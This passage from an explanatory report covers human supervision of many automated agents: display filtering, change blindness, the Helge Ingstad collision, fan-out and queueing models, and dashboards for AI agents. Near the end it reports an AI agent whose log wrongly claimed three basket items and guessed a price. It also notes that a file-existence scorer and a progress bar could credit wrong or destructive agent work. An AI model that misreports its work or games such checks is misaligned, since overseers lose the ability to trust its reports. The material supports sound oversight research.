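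| Gross tonnage | Tracked radar targets | Activated AIS targets | Sleeping AIS targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 500 to 9,999 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| 10,000 or more | 40 | 40 | 200 |

Activated targets show details such as course and speed that sleeping targets do not, so the standard allows for five times as many sleeping targets as activated ones. Putting a target to sleep resembles dimming it, since the officer can still see where it is and activate it. The system may also activate a target automatically, for example when its predicted closest approach falls within limits the officer has set.

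These are minimum capacities for the equipment, not estimates of how many ships an officer can watch. A screen with 40 activated and 200 sleeping targets meets the standard even if nobody could find the dangerous one in time. The system warns when it is near the equipment's target limit, but the number of ships may overload an officer long before then.

A distance filter can remove many sleeping targets. If 240 ships are spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 24 miles, only about 60 are within 12 miles. The rule for a safe range scale also applies to this filter. For 20 minutes' warning, a 12-mile filter is wide enough at a closing speed of 30 knots but not at 40.

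Filtering by class is riskier because it doesn't depend on how close a ship is. Class B equipment is common on yachts and other small craft, so a filter that hides Class B targets will hide a yacht even when it is dead ahead. If the yacht's radar echo is lost among the waves, its AIS symbol may be the only sign of it on the screen. A filter based on predicted closest approach avoids this problem, but a ship that was going to pass safely may turn, so the system has to recalculate continually and bring the symbol back in time.

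### When to remove and when to dim

A display should remove an item only if a fixed rule shows that the item cannot matter yet and the system will restore it automatically in time for the supervisor to act. Otherwise, the display should dim the item. It should never remove or dim anything on the list of items that must not be hidden. The display should also show how many items it has removed and which rule removed them.

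The reason for preferring to dim is that classifications can be wrong. Let w be the share of important items that the system wrongly treats as unimportant. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a supervisor finds 80% of important items in time on the original screen. When the system removes the unimportant items, the supervisor finds 92% of the important ones that are left. When it dims them instead, the supervisor finds 90% of the important items that are still bright and 50% of those it has wrongly dimmed. The overall shares are then

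removing: 92% × (1 − w)

dimming: 90% × (1 − w) + 50% × w

Removing items is better than dimming them only if w is below about 4%. Dimming improves on the original screen until w reaches 25%, but removing is worse than leaving the screen unchanged once w passes 13%. These limits depend on figures that a company would have to measure on its own display. For example, if supervisors hardly ever check dimmed items, the 50% figure falls towards zero and dimming loses most of its advantage.

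For the company with 1,000 agents, the display could replace agents that are switched off with a line such as "310 agents off", provided each one reappears as soon as it starts. It could dim agents that a detector gives low risk scores, rather than remove them, because the detector will sometimes be wrong. An agent that is about to pay an unknown account should stay at full brightness, however low its risk score.

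## Getting a rare change noticed

A supervisor may not notice when an agent's mark changes, even if the mark is large, bright and free of clutter. A change normally causes a brief flicker on the screen, which draws the eye. If the supervisor is looking away at that moment, or another window covers the map, they don't see the flicker. They then have to compare the screen with what they remember of it, and they remember few details.

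St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, describe the usual laboratory version of change blindness, in which people see two pictures of a scene that differ in one prominent item. If even a brief blank screen separates the pictures, finding the difference takes significant time and effort.

Moving symbols make the comparison harder. If ten aircraft move during a two-minute phone call, the supervisor has to work out which symbol is which before they can tell whether one has turned. People can also miss an event without looking away. In an experiment that St. John and Smallman cite, most people counting the passes in a basketball video failed to notice a gorilla that walked into view and beat its chest.

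Supervisors may not realise that they need help. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, participants were overconfident about their ability to detect changes and underestimated how useful automatic detection would be.

### Long watches and rare events

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on patrol aircraft overlooked submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and report its occasional double steps. In a two-hour session, they missed more of the double steps after the first half hour than during it.

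Psychologists still disagree about why people miss rare signals. Some think sustained attention is tiring, and others think monotony lets the mind wander. People may also become less willing to report a doubtful signal once they have learned how rare real ones are. The remedy depends on the cause, because a rest break should help a tired supervisor but won't make real signals more common.

People also miss rare targets more often in searches that last only seconds. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. Participants missed a much larger share of the tools when few of the pictures contained one. Some of these misses may have been hasty answers, since people in later experiments corrected some of their misses when they could change their last response.

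A simple model shows how rarity can cause misses even in someone who is paying full attention. Suppose a person judges how suspicious each item looks, and the scores of harmful and harmless items follow normal distributions whose averages are d standard deviations apart. If a share p of the items is harmful, the person makes the fewest errors by reporting those that score more than

d ÷ 2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d

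standard deviations above the harmless average. With d = 3, the results are as follows.

| Share of items that are harmful | Harmful items missed | Harmless items reported |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 51% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 79% | 0.007% |

A person who makes as few errors as possible will still miss half of the harmful items in the third row. But minimizing errors treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for the third row is the same as for the first. The model also doesn't account for the possibility that people give up a search sooner when they seldom find anything.

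The designer can change the share of harmful items among those the supervisor sees by changing which items need review. At the low threshold, the earlier detector of harmful AI actions caught 95% of these actions, but only one alarm in 1,050 was real. At the high threshold, it caught 47%, and about one alarm in six was real. If the supervisor judges each alarm as in the model, they will dismiss about 79% of the real alarms at the low threshold and 17% at the high one. The detector and supervisor together then catch about 20% of harmful actions at the low threshold and 39% at the high one.

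This assumes that the supervisor's judgement is independent of the detector's score and that the supervisor has time to judge 2,000 alarms an hour, which favours the low threshold. Seeded events, known test events placed among the real ones, would also make harmful items less rare.

### Missed changes on military displays

Change blindness can occur even when a screen shows few objects. In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004) asked people to identify which of eight objects on a simulated combat display had changed. They needed two or more selections to find it on nearly a third of trials, and did no better than guessing on 15% of trials.

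A change is harder to notice when others happen at the same time. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, people watched a military map for icons that appeared or disappeared. They detected 79.6% of changes that happened alone and 69.3% of changes that happened alongside two others. When three changes happened together, people detected all three 37% of the time. That is close to the 33% expected if they detected each one independently, so noticing one change apparently did little to help them notice the others. They were also worse at noticing disappearances than appearances, which matters when a display removes a symbol because it has lost the signal.

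Interruptions also make changes easier to miss. St. John and Smallman report that people doing an air-defence task missed up to 48% of the significant changes that occurred during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds, and 30% even when they could watch the display in real time. In a related study, people working without aids made errors 60% of the time when finding the most significant events.

In the seven-stage chain from the first section, if the supervisor found only 52% of events on the screen, the share they acted on would fall from about 70% to 38%.

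The laboratory figures could be too high or too low for a real control room. Experienced supervisors know their displays and have more at stake, which could help them notice changes. But the participants in these experiments knew to expect changes, and Spak, in *Enhancing change detection of the unexpected in monitoring tasks*, considers unexpected events particularly difficult to detect.

### A table of changes

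Smallman and St. John's remedy is a display called CHEX, short for "Change History EXplicit". The software continuously compares the situation with its earlier state and adds each significant change to a table. After an interruption, the user reads the table instead of searching the map for differences. The user can also sort the table, since some tasks call for reviewing changes in the order they happened and others for starting with the most threatening.

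The table also keeps changes that have since reversed. If an AI agent connects to an outside server and disconnects while the supervisor is at lunch, a map of current states looks the same before and after, but the table has two new rows.

St. John and Smallman divide recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing for it, remembering what one was doing, detecting what has changed, and working out what the changes mean. CHEX mainly helps with detecting changes. They argue that simply adding pop-up alerts does little to improve detection. An alert that appears during an interruption may have disappeared, or be covered by ten others, by the time the user returns.

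The table depends on rules for what counts as significant, which St. John and Smallman compare to trip wires. Let c be the share of important changes that the rules catch, and r the chance that the supervisor reads a listed change in time. Relying on the table alone, the supervisor then finds

c × r

of the important changes. In the worst result above, people without aids found 52%. Rules that catch 90% of changes would improve on this only if the supervisor read more than 58% of the important rows in time. A supervisor who also watches the map may find some of the changes the rules missed, so the table should not replace it.

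The number of rows also matters. In the running example, a rule that wrongly lists one harmless action in 10,000 adds ten rows during a half-hour absence, which a supervisor can read in a minute or two. A rule that wrongly lists one in 100 adds about 1,000 rows.

Reading even a short table takes attention from other work. A tool that helps people detect changes can make them less accurate at other parts of the job, such as classifying aircraft, when they have to do everything at once. A company should therefore test such a tool under the supervisor's full workload.

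### A shape that breaks

A display can also make a change noticeable by combining readings into one shape. Suppose it shows eight readings from an agent along eight spokes, scaled so that each normal value is the same distance from the centre. Lines between neighbouring values then form a regular octagon. If one reading rises by half, the supervisor can see that corner stick out without reading any numbers. Designers have proposed shapes like this for the control rooms of nuclear power plants.

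The display needs a reliable normal value for every reading. If a nightly backup always multiplies the number of files an agent opens, the octagon will become irregular every night unless the normal value allows for the backup. The shape can also hide a change that affects every reading equally. If all eight rise by 20%, the octagon stays regular and only gets larger, so the display needs a fixed outline for comparison.

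Shapes work best with few readings. In a single polygon with a radius of 500 pixels and 1,000 corners, one for each agent, the corners are about three pixels apart, so one unusual agent appears as a thin spike. Giving each agent its own octagon doesn't solve the problem. On a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, each of the 1,000 octagons gets a space about 45 pixels wide, and the supervisor has to search for the broken one.

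A shape drawn from the readings can reveal an odd combination that nobody has written a rule for, but only if the supervisor looks while the combination lasts. A table of changes keeps a record for later, though it leaves out any change that doesn't match its rules. The table will probably help more if the supervisor is often interrupted, and the shape may work better for someone watching a few closely related readings.

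### The frigate that nobody followed

On 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the oil tanker Sola TS near Bergen, in waters that a traffic centre on the island of Fedje was supposed to monitor. Seven of the frigate's 137 crew had minor injuries, and the frigate later sank. The centre's operators watch ships by radar and AIS, give them information and can direct traffic. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part One Report on the Collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) examines both ships and the centre. *Rapport etter sammenstøt mellom KNM Helge Ingstad og Sola TS* is the internal review by the Norwegian Coastal Administration (Kystverket), which runs the centre.

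The frigate's crew phoned the centre at 2:38 a.m. to report that the ship was about to enter the area from the north, and gave its route. The operator recorded this in the centre's log. He also saw an echo that he assumed was the frigate, but only on one of the three overview screens above his three main ones, because the main screens covered only 1 to 1.5 nautical miles beyond the boundary and the frigate was 3 to 4 miles away.

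The frigate was receiving AIS signals but not sending any, so the centre's system did not label or track it automatically. The operator had to plot it by selecting its echo for tracking. Operators normally did this once a ship entered the area shown on their main screens. The frigate entered that area at 2:50, but the operator forgot to plot it.

Several functions that might have made up for this were missing or not in use.

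| Function | State that night | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic plotting of ships without AIS, with warnings | In the software, but not in use | No track and no collision warning |
| Estimating a ship's position after losing its signal | Not ready for operational use | Nothing marked the frigate's position when its echo vanished |
| Showing the navy's encrypted AIS | Available at the centre, but the frigate was not sending it | No name, course or speed |
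| Main work screen | Zoomed in on the oil terminal from 3:45 | The frigate was outside the picture |

The coastal administration had left automatic plotting off because the first centre to try it found it did not suit the work well enough. The frigate would probably have appeared on the centre's screens if it had sent encrypted AIS, but the navy and the coastal administration had never agreed on procedures for this. The accident board found that this was partly because of a mistaken belief that the centre lacked the right encryption key.

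The frigate's echo was weak at times. According to Kystverket, it disappeared for 2 minutes and 40 seconds from 3:34, in an area where the terrain affects radar coverage.

At 3:45, the tanker's pilot reported that it was leaving the terminal. The operator zoomed in to check three ships approaching from the south and concluded that the tanker had enough time to turn. The frigate was then 5.65 miles to the north, off his screen. He left the screen zoomed in and did not tell other ships about the tanker's departure. Shortly before the collision, the two vessels' combined speed was roughly 24 knots. To give 15 minutes' warning of ships closing at that speed, the display would have had to reach 6 miles to the north, which would have included the frigate.

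At 3:58:03, the pilot asked the centre which ship was coming towards him. The operator replied that he had no information about it and saw only an echo. He plotted the echo at 3:58:54, but Kystverket found that the track took nearly 40 seconds to settle. At 3:59:40, the operator remembered the earlier phone call and told the pilot that the ship might be the Helge Ingstad. These times are the accident board's and differ from Kystverket's by several seconds.

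The pilot called the frigate by name, and it answered at 4:00:02. The collision came at 4:01:15. The accident board calculated that the frigate could have avoided it by turning hard to starboard at least 38 seconds before impact, which left 35 seconds to act after the frigate answered. If the echo had been labelled with the frigate's name, the operator could have given the name in his first reply, about 70 seconds earlier, which would have roughly tripled the time available.

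Tiredness may have contributed to the operator's lapse. It was his first night shift after a long period off, and he had not slept since the previous morning. The Accident Investigation Board Norway also found that AIS had reduced the amount of manual plotting at the centre. This looks like a rarity effect, since the system tracked most ships automatically and operators seldom had to remember an untracked one. Civilian ships without AIS had to report their positions by radio, but naval ships were exempt, so the operator got no further reminders.

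### What happened aboard the two ships

The crews made separate errors, and a better display at the centre might not have prevented the collision. The frigate's officer of the watch thought the tanker's bright deck lights belonged to a stationary object near the terminal. Neither he nor his assistant had selected the tanker for tracking, so the frigate's system gave no collision alarm for it. Between 3:56 and 3:59, the crew acknowledged five alarms for ships on the other side, which the officer already knew about. The accident board thinks these alarms probably drew attention away from the tanker.

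The tanker's deck lights also made its navigation lights hard to see, and its crew had not plotted any ships on radar. When the pilot told the frigate to turn to starboard, he did not say he was calling from the tanker ahead. The officer thought one of the three northbound ships was calling and replied that he could not turn yet. An earlier warning would have helped only if it had corrected this misunderstanding, for example by saying that the lights belonged to a moving tanker.

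### Markers, labels and handovers

The centre's log contained the frigate's name and route, and its radar showed an echo, but nothing on the screen connected the two. The display could have put a marker with the ship's name on the map as soon as the operator logged the call, and kept it there until someone attached it to an echo or deliberately removed it.

The system could also remind the operator about any ship in the log that still had no track 15 minutes after reporting in. This reminder would have come at about 2:55, more than an hour before the collision. The frigate's own crew normally left automatic detection off because it produced too many pointless alarms near the coast. The reminder would cause far fewer false alarms than a warning for every unidentified echo, because it applies only to ships that have reported, but it won't catch a ship that never reports.

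A label should remain on the screen when the signal disappears, because people are worse at noticing disappearances. It has to look different from a real detection and show how long ago the last detection was. At 17 knots, the frigate covered about 1,400 metres while its echo was missing. If it had turned by 10 degrees at the start, a marker that continued straight would have been about 240 metres off by the end. The display should therefore draw a growing area of possible positions instead of a precise point. The system may also attach the label to the wrong ship when an echo returns, so the operator should confirm the match when two echoes are close together. The frigate, for example, overtook a yacht shortly before the collision.

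The change log should record when a ship reports in, when its signal disappears and returns, and when someone plots it or cancels its marker. It should also list expected events that have not happened, such as a ship that has yet to appear. A log that records only sensor data would not have shown that the plot was missing.

Handovers need similar care. The frigate's officers changed watch between 3:45 and 3:53, while the tanker was turning away from the terminal. The outgoing officer had read the name "Sola TS" on the radar at some point, but either he didn't mention it or his successor didn't take it in. If the new officer had been required to go through a list of unresolved items on the radar, the two might have checked the object they both took for a fixed installation.

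A supervisor of 1,000 AI agents could use the same kind of list. Suppose an agent reports that it will change a payment system and then stops sending data. Its label should stay on the screen with the time of its last signal, and the planned change should stay in the log as unconfirmed. A supervisor returning from a break should see both before the routine changes, and the display should keep them first until someone finds out what the agent did.

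## Deciding how many agents one person can supervise

A marker or a change log can show that an agent needs help, but the supervisor still has to find time to help. People can usually work on only one complex problem at a time. The number of agents one person can supervise therefore depends on how often the agents need help and how long each problem takes.

### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to set it right again. The formula is

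fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent can work alone for 27 minutes and each intervention takes 3 minutes, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise, is 27 ÷ 3 + 1 = 10. While the first agent works alone, the supervisor can help the other nine for 3 minutes each and return when the first needs help again.

In the running example, each of the 1,000 agents takes an action every 18 seconds. If a supervisor needs 10 seconds to read an action, 8 seconds are left before the same agent acts again, so the fan-out is 8 ÷ 10 + 1 = 1.8. Reading every action would take about 556 people working without pause.

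A higher fan-out is not always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot lengthens its neglect time. An agent at half speed might run alone for 54 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 19, but 19 such agents do less work than ten at full speed. Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. If it rises from 3 minutes to 4, the fan-out falls from 10 to 7.75.

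The formula also counts only the problems that reach the supervisor. Suppose a detector raises about six alarms an hour for the 1,000 agents. Each agent triggers an alarm about once every 10,000 minutes, so at 3 minutes per alarm, one person could apparently supervise more than 3,300 agents. But at that threshold, the detector described earlier misses more than half of the harmful actions. A high fan-out can therefore mean either that the agents are reliable or that the detector is missing their failures.

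### Why ten is too many

With ten agents, the supervisor is busy every minute of the shift, and the schedule works only if the agents need help strictly in turn. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. That limit alone would reduce the number of agents from ten to seven.

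Real problems also arrive at irregular times. The results below come from a standard queueing model in which neglect times and interaction times follow exponential distributions with the same averages as before. The model assumes that the supervisor notices every problem immediately and deals with problems in order.

| Agents | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for help | Requests that wait more than 5 minutes |
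|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 1.1 minutes | 8% |
| 7 | 64% | 2.9 minutes | 22% |
| 10 | 83% | 6.1 minutes | 45% |

With ten agents, an average of only 7.5 are working properly, although the supervisor has nothing to do 17% of the time. The supervisor is idle when no agent needs help, and cannot use that time on problems that arise later.

The model assumes that agents run into trouble independently. If a shared database fails and stops all ten at once, the last agent waits 27 minutes.

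Supervisors can also share a pool of agents. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, from NASA, concerns teams of remote pilots who jointly manage multiple aircraft. In the model above, two supervisors sharing 14 agents would cut the average wait from 2.9 minutes to 1.4, because either can help when the other is busy. The gain would be smaller in practice, since a supervisor who takes over an unfamiliar agent first has to find out what it was doing.

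### Problems that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell divide an agent's waiting time into three parts. An agent waits while the supervisor works on its problem, which the interaction time already includes. It may also wait in a queue while the supervisor helps another agent, or wait because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help. Their revised formula is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing time + unnoticed time) + 1

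Suppose an agent can work alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help. If the operator takes 5 minutes to notice and the agent then waits 1 minute in a queue, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise, is 27 ÷ (3 + 5 + 1) + 1 = 4. Without those delays, it would be 27 ÷ 3 + 1 = 10.

Halving the interaction time would raise the number of agents one person can supervise to only 4.6, and removing the queue would raise it to 4.4. If the supervisor noticed every problem immediately, the number would be 7.75, or about six after allowing for the longer queue that the extra agents would cause. In this example, making problems easier to notice on the display would help more than speeding up the supervisor's work.

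Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, nine of them active-duty military personnel or officers in training. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Delays averaged 81.5 seconds for interaction, 35.0 seconds for queueing and 263.7 seconds for problems the person had not noticed. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the delay in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the delays lowered the estimated capacity in the harder sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

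The 36% reduction occurred even with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Another version summarized upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. People who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that already needed help.

These figures come from only three people for each version of the software, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The researchers assumed that anyone inactive while a drone needed help had not noticed the problem, so they may have counted some silent thinking as not noticing. The experiment supports measuring unnoticed time separately, but it does not establish a safe number of drones. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction.

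Later NASA research also found that operators could focus on only one issue at a time, according to the magazine Aerospace America. A consultant who attended the researchers' presentation said they had indicated that more than four aircraft per person would be problematic.

### Watching a swarm as a group

One person can direct many more robots by giving orders to groups. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compares two displays for this kind of work. Participants supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones and helped each group find and move to the best available site.

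One display showed all 800 drones as small coloured marks. The other showed each group as a single icon divided into quarters representing drones that were exploring, favouring a site, committed to a site or moving to it. Each quarter was brighter when more drones were in that state. During the task, participants answered questions such as which group had reached majority support for a particular site.

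| Question about | Correct with individual display | Correct with group display |
|---|---|---|
| What was happening | 59% | 92% |
| What it meant | 72% | 88% |
| What would happen next | 65% | 90% |
| All questions | 65% | 90% |

The results differed much less. The chosen sites averaged 92.1 out of 100 in value with the group display and 90.3 with the individual one, which was not a statistically significant difference. The group display also covered slightly more of the screen, because people kept information windows open. Roundtree and colleagues take this as a sign that the icons alone did not give people enough information.

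The comparison combines separate experiments at two universities, with 28 people in each, so the display may not explain the whole difference. The questions were also about groups and sites, which suited the group display. That display could not have shown which drone had failed, because one drone in 200 changes a quarter's share by only half a percentage point.

Roundtree and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. Abstract displays did worse than individual ones when people had to guide a swarm to one place and keep it away from another. Abstract displays did as well or better when people had to recognise a swarm's structure, or when the communication link was limited.

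### One commander and more than 100 robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The evidence comes from field trials in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, as part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed swarms of flying and ground robots through a mock town. The swarms often included more than 100 real and simulated vehicles.

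The commander usually chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the software selected suitable robots. Robots that got in each other's way first tried to solve the problem themselves, and drones flew back on their own for new batteries. Without this help, the task would have been impossible, because a commander who had to attend to each of 100 drones once per 15-minute battery charge would have nine seconds for each.

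Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. About 3% of the estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the overload threshold, but the share was 16% during a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, when the commander was trying to keep as many robots as possible in action.

The longest overload came later in the same shift and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. The commander was trying to find out how many vehicles were still active, how many the simulated enemy had disabled and how many drones needed new batteries. The highest single estimate also came while the commander was working out the state of particular vehicles. The headset showed how many vehicles of each type were available, but the commander could not get these answers from that count. A running count of vehicles in each state, with a list of the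 vehicles behind each number, might have helped.

The idea of "one person" supervising the drones also needs some qualification, because other staff changed batteries, watched for safety problems and revived disabled drones. Both commanders had also helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The workload figures are uncertain because the researchers could not measure visual workload and instead used averages from a model of a different task.

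The commander may have missed things even though the workload was low. In this mission, losing a few robots mattered little because others could take over their tasks. If one robot could cause serious harm by itself, the same number of robots might be far too many for one person to supervise.

### Supervising autonomous ships

Ships are much less interchangeable than the robots in a swarm, and a single collision can be a disaster. Companies plan to supervise autonomous ships from control rooms on shore, called remote operation centres. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator study of 32 people, either gamers or ships' navigators.

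Participants supervised one ship or three. After watching for 5 or 30 minutes, they had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. In one scenario the automation detected the event and handed over control, and in the other the participant had to detect it and take over. Some participants had a decision support system.

People performed worse with three ships than with one, with less time, and without decision support. Longer monitoring made them more bored but had only minor effects on performance, and neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. The experiment doesn't show whether two ships would be acceptable. Its five factors had two settings each, which makes 32 combinations for 32 participants, so the results provide little evidence about any particular combination, such as three ships and 20 seconds.

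If a ship needs help within twenty seconds, it can't wait in a queue. Suppose each ship needs 3 minutes of help once every ten hours on average. While the supervisor of three ships is helping one of them, the chance that another will need help is 2 × 3 ÷ 600, or 1%. In a year of continuous operation, the three ships make about 2,600 requests, of which about 26 arrive while the supervisor is busy. With ten ships, about 390 requests a year arrive while the supervisor is busy. The number of overlaps grows roughly with the square of the number of ships, and fog or heavy traffic that affects several ships together would cause more.

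In newer work, Man and Persson examine remote centres for electric ferries, where operators may have to supervise several vessels at once. They name situation awareness, workload and trust in automation as central concerns. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, expects decisions to become harder because operators will lack the physical cues they would have on board. An operator on shore cannot feel the ship roll, for example, and depends on the display.

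*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* asked experienced ships' masters about taking over control and whether factors such as traffic, weather and fatigue made a difference. Their answers can help a company choose realistic simulator scenarios, but they are opinions rather than measured response times.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a mandatory one in 2032. Its principles keep a human master responsible even for a fully autonomous ship, and require the master to have the means to intervene when necessary. One master may oversee several ships. The duty to be able to intervene doesn't translate directly into a number of ships, so an operator needs evidence that its supervisors can respond in time with the number it assigns to each of them.

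### Choosing the ratio and the view

Designers choosing a ratio of agents to supervisors should start with the events that the display must never hide and how long a person has to respond to each. In the earlier queueing model, 8% of requests wait more than five minutes when one person supervises four agents, and about 2% still do with two agents, so reducing the ratio cannot guarantee a quick response. Urgent requests also need to interrupt less urgent work, and a second person should be available in case two urgent requests coincide. If an agent can pause safely until someone helps it, a long wait only delays the work, and a higher ratio may be acceptable.

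A company should then try the planned ratio in a simulation and measure the neglect, interaction, queueing and unnoticed times. Measurements with fewer agents are a poor guide because the interaction, queueing and unnoticed times tend to rise with the number of agents. The ratio is too high if too many of the listed events get a late response or if the supervisor is busy for more than 70% of the busiest hour. The company should use a lower ratio for new agents, or old ones with new software, until it has measured how often they need help.

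The ratio also depends on whether the display shows the group or individual agents. A group view works well when the agents do the same work and can replace one another, and the supervisor makes decisions about the group. The display should bring up an individual agent when that agent does something on the list, differs greatly from the others or stops reporting. It should also do so before the supervisor gives an order that would affect some agents differently, such as sending a group of drones on a long flight when three have weak batteries. The group view should stay visible beside the individual agent.

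Sometimes so many agents need individual attention that the supervisor has to go back to managing them as a group. If 40 agents fail together, examining each for 3 minutes would take two hours. The supervisor should be able to pause all 40 with one command, if the agents can stop safely, and then examine them one by one, starting with those that could do the most harm.

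## Building dashboards for many AI agents

AI agents are harder to display on a dashboard than ships because most of what they produce is text. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the AI company Anthropic that one task generates about 12 actions and 3,200 words, and an average reading speed of 238 words a minute. At those rates, an agent that takes 200 actions an hour writes about 53,000 words an hour, which would take a person almost four hours to read.

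The dashboard therefore has to pick out the small part of the record that deserves a look. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026), a conceptual paper without data, similarly describes overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention.

### What current dashboards show

ParallelPilot is a prototype for programmers who run several coding agents at once. It shows each task as a card in one of three columns, for finished, running and upcoming work. The card for a running task lists the files the agent has touched and gives a one-line summary of its activity. If the agent asks a question, the card turns yellow and blinks, and the question appears beside it. A card turns green when the agent reports that it has finished.

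Long and colleagues chose the signals after interviewing 14 programmers, most of whom ran two to four agents at a time. The programmers usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. They were most likely to miss the questions and errors. These signals suit someone who wants to keep work moving, but an agent that does the wrong thing quickly and without asking questions triggers none of them until it reports success.

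*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Opening a desk shows an activity feed that separates the agent's reasoning from its actions, a timeline of how long each step took, and a count of the tokens (units of text) used in each call to the language model. A second model can audit the work by breaking the task into criteria and checking each one against the agent's record and files. It then either marks the task as solved or sends the agent back to it.

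*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the third tool, which has a row for each project instead of each agent. Each row has a bar. The dark part shows progress backed by evidence, and the light part shows an agent's earlier estimate. Counters show how many projects have stalled or need a decision, and the header shows how much of each account's usage quota remains.

To move the bar, an agent submits a receipt that names an item on the project's checklist and the files that support it. In one simulated example, test runs make up 30% of a project. A receipt that raises the number of finished runs from 17 to 23 out of 30 adds six points, which takes the project from 58.4% to 64.4%. The software accepts the receipt only if the item is on the checklist and the files match their hashes, short codes that change if a file's contents change. This confirms that the files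 are the ones the agent reported, but the user still has to judge whether the results are right. The bar also measures only progress, so an agent that finished the six runs but deleted the project's backups would add the same six points.

### What their evaluations left out

Long and colleagues had 16 programmers work on two sets of six small programming jobs, one with the ParallelPilot dashboard and one without, for up to 20 minutes each. With the dashboard, the programmers finished an average of 5.7 jobs instead of 4.2, and completed 63% more jobs per minute. At their busiest, they ran an average of 3.25 agents at once instead of 2.31.

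Participants also rated their ability to notice when an agent had finished or needed them at 6.2 out of 7 with ParallelPilot and 3.6 without it. Nobody measured what they actually noticed, and people in St. John and Smallman's earlier research overestimated how well they detected changes. Participants' ratings of how well they could redirect an agent hardly changed. Nine of the 16 saw no difference in how easy the results were to verify, four preferred ParallelPilot for this, and three preferred working without it.

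The researchers checked that the reported changes existed, but did not ask participants to review the code systematically and did not measure how accurately participants could verify it. The dashboard may therefore have helped people accept more faulty work as well as more good work. Some participants said they thought less about the details when the software kept track for them.

AgentGUI's evaluation measured how well people found information. Eight people each answered questions about two traces (records of an agent's steps), using AgentGUI for one and an existing dashboard for the other. With AgentGUI, they averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the existing dashboard. But they knew from the questions what to look for, and they had guidance in the quiz on where to find it. A supervisor of many agents usually has neither kind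 of help. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested people steering live agents or supervising several at once.

They did test the automatic audit on an agent that had to produce 15 files from a simulated patient's records. They ran the test 50 times with each of four small language models. After one audit, the completion rate rose from 10% to 26% for the smallest model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. However, the scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so an agent could score 100% even if all 15 files contained wrong answers.

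About 30 members of Ye and colleagues' laboratory use Project Progress Desk every day, which shows that they find the overview useful enough to keep using. One workspace held 36 projects, ten of which had stalled or needed a decision. Ye and colleagues have not yet measured whether the overview helps anyone find a stalled project sooner, but they plan a controlled comparison with an ordinary project table.

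### Finding one agent's mistakes

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, examined whether people can tell from a trace that an agent has made a mistake, a question these evaluations mostly left out. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and displays its plan, its actions, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

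In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a pizza in a restaurant's online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate the saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The one wrong pizza order came from a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

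In the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it guessed it six times. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, which affected the price.

These results are for the person and agent together, so they do not show what share of the agent's errors people missed. One participant noticed an error in the recipe list and decided it did not matter.

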